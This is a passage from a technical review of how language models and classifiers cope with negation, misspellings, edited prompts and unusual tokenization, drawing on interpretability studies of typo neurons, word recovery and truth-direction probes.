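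BERT did much better on the edited reviews, where its accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. In NLI, after training on about 500,000 pairs, it labelled 90.4% of the original pairs correctly but only 54.3% of those with an edited premise. Earlier work had found that a classifier could label about 69% of NLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a classifier that does this misses changes to the premise.

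Training on edited texts helped, though it modestly reduced accuracy on original NLI pairs. Kaushik and colleagues compared two BERT models, each trained on 8,300 NLI pairs. Including edited pairs raised accuracy on pairs with edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, and lowered it on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. On film reviews, the same approach raised BERT's accuracy on edited texts from 86.1% to 95.1%. Some of that gain may come from recognising the workers' style, since another BERT model could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But accuracy also rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, which the workers hadn't edited.

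*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues that this approach helps less if workers change only some of the features that matter, which may happen when they rely on a few simple patterns. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a language model make larger changes to the text. Training on these edits sometimes improved sentiment classifiers more than training on human edits did.

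### Changed instructions for writing code

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) looked for both failures in six larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have newer successors. They tested code writing rather than classification, altering 50 programming problems from LeetCode and checking whether the models' programs still passed the tests for the *original* problems.

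One kind of edit replaced a decisive word, such as "maximum" with "minimum". The programs still passed the original tests in 46% of cases, which suggests that the models had often ignored the change. Replacing an ordinary word with obscure jargon gave a pass rate of 56%. Another edit, tried on only three of the models, gradually deleted the description, and the pass rate stayed at about 85%. Ismailov and Asanova report that this removed up to 90% of the prompt, but their stated procedure, deleting 10% of the remaining words ten times, removes only about 65%.

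They conclude that the models often ignore both harmless and meaning-changing edits. But the 46% is an uncertain measure of obstinacy. It covers prompts with up to ten successive word changes, some of which may have left the original solution valid. On the other hand, a program that failed the original tests may just have contained a mistake, since the models failed on 8% to 15% of the problems even without edits.

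Memorisation probably explains much of the result. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral one, the pass rate after decisive word changes fell from 46% to 34%. The descriptive name may have led the models to reproduce a familiar solution instead of following the changed instructions. A classifier is less likely to have memorised an answer for a new customer comment, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary text classification.

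## What happens inside the model

A classifier that mislabels a text with a misspelled word may have failed to identify the intended word, or it may have identified the word but not used it properly. Similarly, a model that answers a negated question wrongly may lack the rule for negation or apply it unreliably. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, so they examine the numbers inside the network.

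A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state, which also carries information from other tokens. Researchers can read these vectors to find out what information is present. Altering the vectors while the model runs gives stronger evidence, because a model may contain information that it never uses. All the studies below examine language models that generate text, so applying their findings to fine-tuned classifiers is an extrapolation.

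### Neurons and heads that respond to typing errors

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave ten models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word being defined ("cygnet"). They kept only definitions that the model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, so that "young" might become "youneg".

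This error also splits "young" into two tokens. To separate the two effects, they made a third version with the correct spelling but the same number of tokens, such as *y* and *oung*. They then scored every neuron, which is one of the numbers that a layer computes on the way to the next hidden state:

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}}, s_n^{\text{split}}\right).$$

Here $s_n$ is the average activity of neuron $n$ on each version. A high score means the neuron responds more to the misspelling than to either correctly spelled version. Tsuji and colleagues call the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons".

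All ten models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. The Gemma 2 models also had many in the first fifth of their layers, and the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models also had many in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers repair a word from its immediate neighbours, while the middle layers use the wider context. They base this idea on earlier research into what layers do. Their experiment didn't test it, because it didn't vary the context.

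They then switched off the typo neurons by setting them to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models. With no neurons switched off, accuracy on clean definitions was 100%.

| Model | Clean, random neurons off | Clean, typo neurons off | Misspelled, nothing off | Misspelled, random neurons off | Misspelled, typo neurons off |
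|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 83 | 94 | 93 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 | 86 | 92 | 92 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99 | 93 | 96 | 96 | 85 |

If typo neurons mainly repaired misspellings, switching them off would do more harm to misspelled text than to clean text. In the smallest Gemma model, switching them off lowered scores on both kinds of text by 14 points more than switching off random neurons did. Only three of the ten models, all Qwen models, lost clearly more on misspelled text, by about five points each. Most typo neurons therefore seem to process words in general. Tsuji and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error disturbs.

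They also compared definitions that Gemma 2 models still answered correctly after the error with definitions they got wrong because of it. Correct answers were associated with more typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. In the two larger models, wrong answers were associated with more typo neurons in the earliest layers. This suggests that repair happens in the early middle layers, but the evidence is a correlation from a single run with 100 definitions in each group.

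The results for attention heads are harder to interpret. A head controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and the heads that reacted most to errors spread their attention more widely. Switching off 22 such heads in the largest Gemma model reduced accuracy on clean definitions to 69%, but switching off 22 random heads reduced it to 35%. In the smallest Qwen model, the corresponding figures were 46% and 97%. Each comparison used only one random selection of heads, so the result could depend on whether that selection included a single vital head.

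### Rebuilding words from single letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They took models trained on ordinary subword tokens and gave them correctly spelled questions with every letter as a separate token.

For each hidden state, they listed the five vocabulary tokens whose vectors matched it best. A layer had recovered the word "France" from a question if the token for "France" appeared in any of that layer's lists. The recovery score is the share of the question's distinct tokens that a layer recovers. The table shows results for a set of easy science questions, with the score from each model's best layer. The first and last columns are percentages.

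| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with single letters (points) | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9 |

The scores fell slightly when a word counted only if it appeared at the positions of its own letters, but the pattern didn't change, so stray matches elsewhere in the question can't explain the result.

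To find out whether the models need these words, Yang and colleagues removed them. At the letters of each word, they replaced the hidden state $h$ with

$$h - \langle h, w\rangle\, w,$$

where $w$ is the vector that stands for the word in the model's output layer. If $w$ has length 1, this deletes exactly the part of $h$ that points towards the word and keeps the rest. When the deletion began in an early layer and continued to the last one, accuracy fell substantially. When it began late, accuracy hardly changed. The Llama model recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, yet deleting those did most of the damage. It recovered many more later on, but by then it could do without them.

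This is good evidence that models use the rebuilt words, with two reservations. A deletion that begins earlier also affects more layers, so it should do more harm whether or not the model uses those words. Yang and colleagues also don't report the effect of deleting an unrelated direction, which would show how much of the drop comes from simply disturbing the model.

In one example, they asked the model for the capital of France, again in single letters, and prevented the letters of "France" from exchanging information. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, while "Rome" got 0.17, "Berlin" 0.12 and "Madrid" 0.07. The model still answered with capitals, so it had retained what kind of answer the question called for but had largely lost the information about which country was meant. Blocking the same exchange within every word, in early layers, reduced both recovery scores and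 accuracy on whole benchmarks.

Recovery doesn't fully predict robustness. Qwen had the lowest recovery score in the table but also the smallest loss. Within a model family, better recovery does go with smaller losses, and size seems to matter. Larger Qwen models recovered more words in early layers, and their losses on these questions fell from 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. But a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 58.4 points, although its recovery was broadly comparable to that of the Qwen model of the same size. Either the score misses words that some models store in another form, or some models use the words they recover much better.

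### Unchanged text in unusual tokens

A misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens, so its effect could come from either. Researchers can separate the two by splitting the same text into different tokens from the model's vocabulary. For example, a model that normally reads "cat" as one token can be given *c* and *at* instead. The spelling, meaning and correct answer stay the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from the change in tokens, including their greater number.

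Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this on 20 English benchmarks. With randomly chosen splits, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The percentages overstate robustness because they include answers a model would get right by guessing. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, random splits reduced Llama's accuracy from 86.2% to 67.0%, so it kept 78% of its accuracy but less than half of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing.

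Two further tests suggest that Llama usually recognizes a word split into unusual tokens but can't tell the odd split from a spelling mistake. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to repeat such a word and correct any typing errors, the original model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. They then showed it a real misspelling in normal tokens next to the correct word in unusual ones, and asked which was misspelled. The original model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, where guessing would get 50%.

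The two versions nevertheless behave very differently when they write an answer. Given instructions in single characters, the original Llama and OLMo models produced garbled text, such as "haviin gauests", while the instruction-tuned models mostly wrote fluently. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the original models imitate the misspellings they seem to detect, while instruction tuning teaches a model to answer well however the request is written. This is the clearest case of a model recovering the words but failing at a later step, though the task was writing rather than choosing a label.

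Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed this process inside OLMo 2 7B as it trained. They measured how far unusual tokens and typing errors each shifted the hidden state at the end of a programming task. For both kinds of change, the average shift became smaller during training in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. The model had learned to treat the different versions more alike, but never as identical. The last layer only rescales the vector from the one before, so the growth there doesn't mean that a final step undoes the repair.

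### Twenty-seven languages

English may be an easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. With single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, in the same order.

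Unusual splits usually produce more tokens, and a longer input might itself cause errors. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated one set of science questions using only splits that made the text at most 5% longer. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Language | Normal tokens | Unusual tokens, about the same length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 |
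| German | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Nepali | 57.6 | 50.8 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the performance gap largely persists. That is true of Hungarian and Nepali, but no gap remains in English and French. The average loss over the 24 languages with results is 2.8 points. Splits of nearly normal length tend to resemble the normal ones, so the test is mild.

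A small drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model is robust. Qwen3's accuracy in Gujarati barely changed because its input barely changed. Its tokenizer already breaks Gujarati into almost single characters, which leaves about a dozen possible splits for a typical sentence, compared with about $10^{60}$ with Gemma 3's tokenizer.

Training on unusual splits helped less than Ghosh and Jyothi suggest. They trained a model on 30 copies of each English question, each copy split into tokens differently. Average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits. The model improved at the task but did not become less sensitive to the tokens, since random splits still lowered its accuracy by about 8.6% of its normal score, roughly the same as before.

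### Directions for true and false

For logic, the question is whether a model has an internal record of what is true and whether "not", "and" and "or" change that record correctly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a record with probes, which are small classifiers that read hidden states. A probe learns from simple statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical symbols. If it can separate true from false statements along a straight line through the space of hidden states, that line is called a truth direction.

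The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe reached 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random. The probes therefore detect something the model learned in training.

Bao and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. A direction that ignores "not" would give "Paris is not in France" the same high score as "Paris is in France", and AUROC would fall towards 0. The results improved with more capable models:

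| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The bar for success is low, since anything better than guessing counts. Six out of six doesn't mean that the direction handles negation reliably.

Bao and colleagues tested "and" and "or" only on Llama 3.1 8B, this time with probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements. The probes succeeded with both words on all topics, but did noticeably worse with "or" on three. They suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret.

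AUROC can't show that the model applies the connecting word, "and" or "or". Suppose a direction only counts the true halves of a statement, which gives scores of 0, 1 or 2. Statements with "and" are true only if they score 2, and statements with "or" are true if they score 1 or 2. In both cases, true statements rank above false ones and AUROC is 1.0, although the score doesn't depend on the connecting word. A better test would join one true half and one false half, first with "and" and then with "or". The first statement is false and the second is true, so their scores should differ if the model applies the connecting word.

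Truth directions also contain information that a model's answers don't fully reflect. When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions at random settings, 55.3% of its answers were correct. Among the 80% of answers that a probe rated as true, 64.1% were correct. Bao and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses this information, but they cite earlier experiments in which altering hidden states along a truth direction affected a model's answers.

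### When a probe reads more than one thing

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, warns that an accurate probe may mix the concept it is supposed to measure with an irrelevant one. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises the service, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Probes that compute $T$ and $T + 0.5N$ both rank all reviews correctly by service, since the second gives scores of 1 or 1.5 for good service and 0 or 0.5 for bad. But the second score also changes when only the review's opinion of the food changes.

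Klein trained many probes to score service on reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time, then changed only what the reviews said about the food. For Qwen 2.5 7B, among probes statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. The shift was only 3% to 12% for probes that scored the sentiment of product reviews, where the irrelevant feature was the presence of a negation. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect.

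Klein tested sentiment, so applying the warning to truth directions is an inference. A probe trained only on simple affirmative statements might partly measure how familiar a sentence sounds, which usually correlates with truth. Negation would break that correlation, and the probe would fail even if the model represented the negated statement correctly. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the models, because the kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models. But all their probes learned from the same statements and could have picked up the same irrelevant feature.

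### Three explanations compared

One explanation for the failures is that models rely on surface cues, such as shared words or the presence of "not". The best evidence comes from fine-tuned classifiers, which often keep the same prediction when a negation or an antonym changes the correct label. Llama 2 7B's results on negated statements also fit this explanation, but the larger models generalize at least partly to them. If the explanation is right, errors should occur mainly where the cue and the meaning point to different labels. It would be wrong for a classifier that did equally well on pairs where the two conflict and pairs where they agree.

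Cues explain less about errors on words split into unusual tokens, because the words themselves stay the same. Here the evidence favours a second explanation, that models recover the right word but later steps use it unreliably. The original Llama model could repeat unusually split words almost as well as the tuned version, yet it wrote nonsense. This explanation probably doesn't cover every error, because recovery can also fail, as the "France" example shows, and it seems to be weaker in smaller models.

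This explanation would fail if the intended word were missing from the hidden states in nearly all wrong answers, and if inserting the word there restored the right label. Tsuji and colleagues come closest to this test by comparing successes and failures, but they count active neurons and don't check whether the word is present. For logic, the corresponding finding would be that hidden states already misrepresent a negated statement whenever the answer is wrong. Showing this requires a probe that passes checks like Klein's.

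The test may also be at fault, as with Hasan and colleagues' negated questions that invite agreement. But this doesn't explain errors that persist when the wording is clear and people agree on the labels, such as the failures on JevBench's unambiguous negation tests. It also doesn't explain GPT-5.4's contradictions on CRTBench, which don't depend on the labels. Tests with unusual tokens can't have this fault, because the model receives the same text both times.

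Reliance on cues therefore best explains fine-tuned classifiers' errors on negation, unreliable use best explains errors on correctly spelled words in unusual tokens, and ambiguous wording best explains the strongest language models' errors on negated questions. Errors on misspelled words probably come from both failed recovery and unreliable use, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

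### What may carry over to fine-tuned classifiers

BERT might rebuild words more easily than the models in these studies. Each of its tokens draws on the tokens to both sides, so the first token of a misspelled word can use the last one. In a model that generates text, a token draws only on earlier ones, so the whole word is available only at its last token. However, BERT is much smaller than these models, and the smaller versions of Qwen and Gemma handled single letters worst.

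Fine-tuning makes the outcome harder to predict. Training on sentiment labels rewards a classifier only for using information that helps separate positive from negative reviews, so it might stop using words it still recovers from misspellings. The classifier may also fail to recover words far more often from misspellings that an attack such as Charmer finds than from random ones.

Researchers could test this directly by applying Yang and colleagues' method to a BERT sentiment classifier. They would take reviews whose predicted label Charmer had flipped from positive to negative with one edit, and check whether each layer still represents the intended word.
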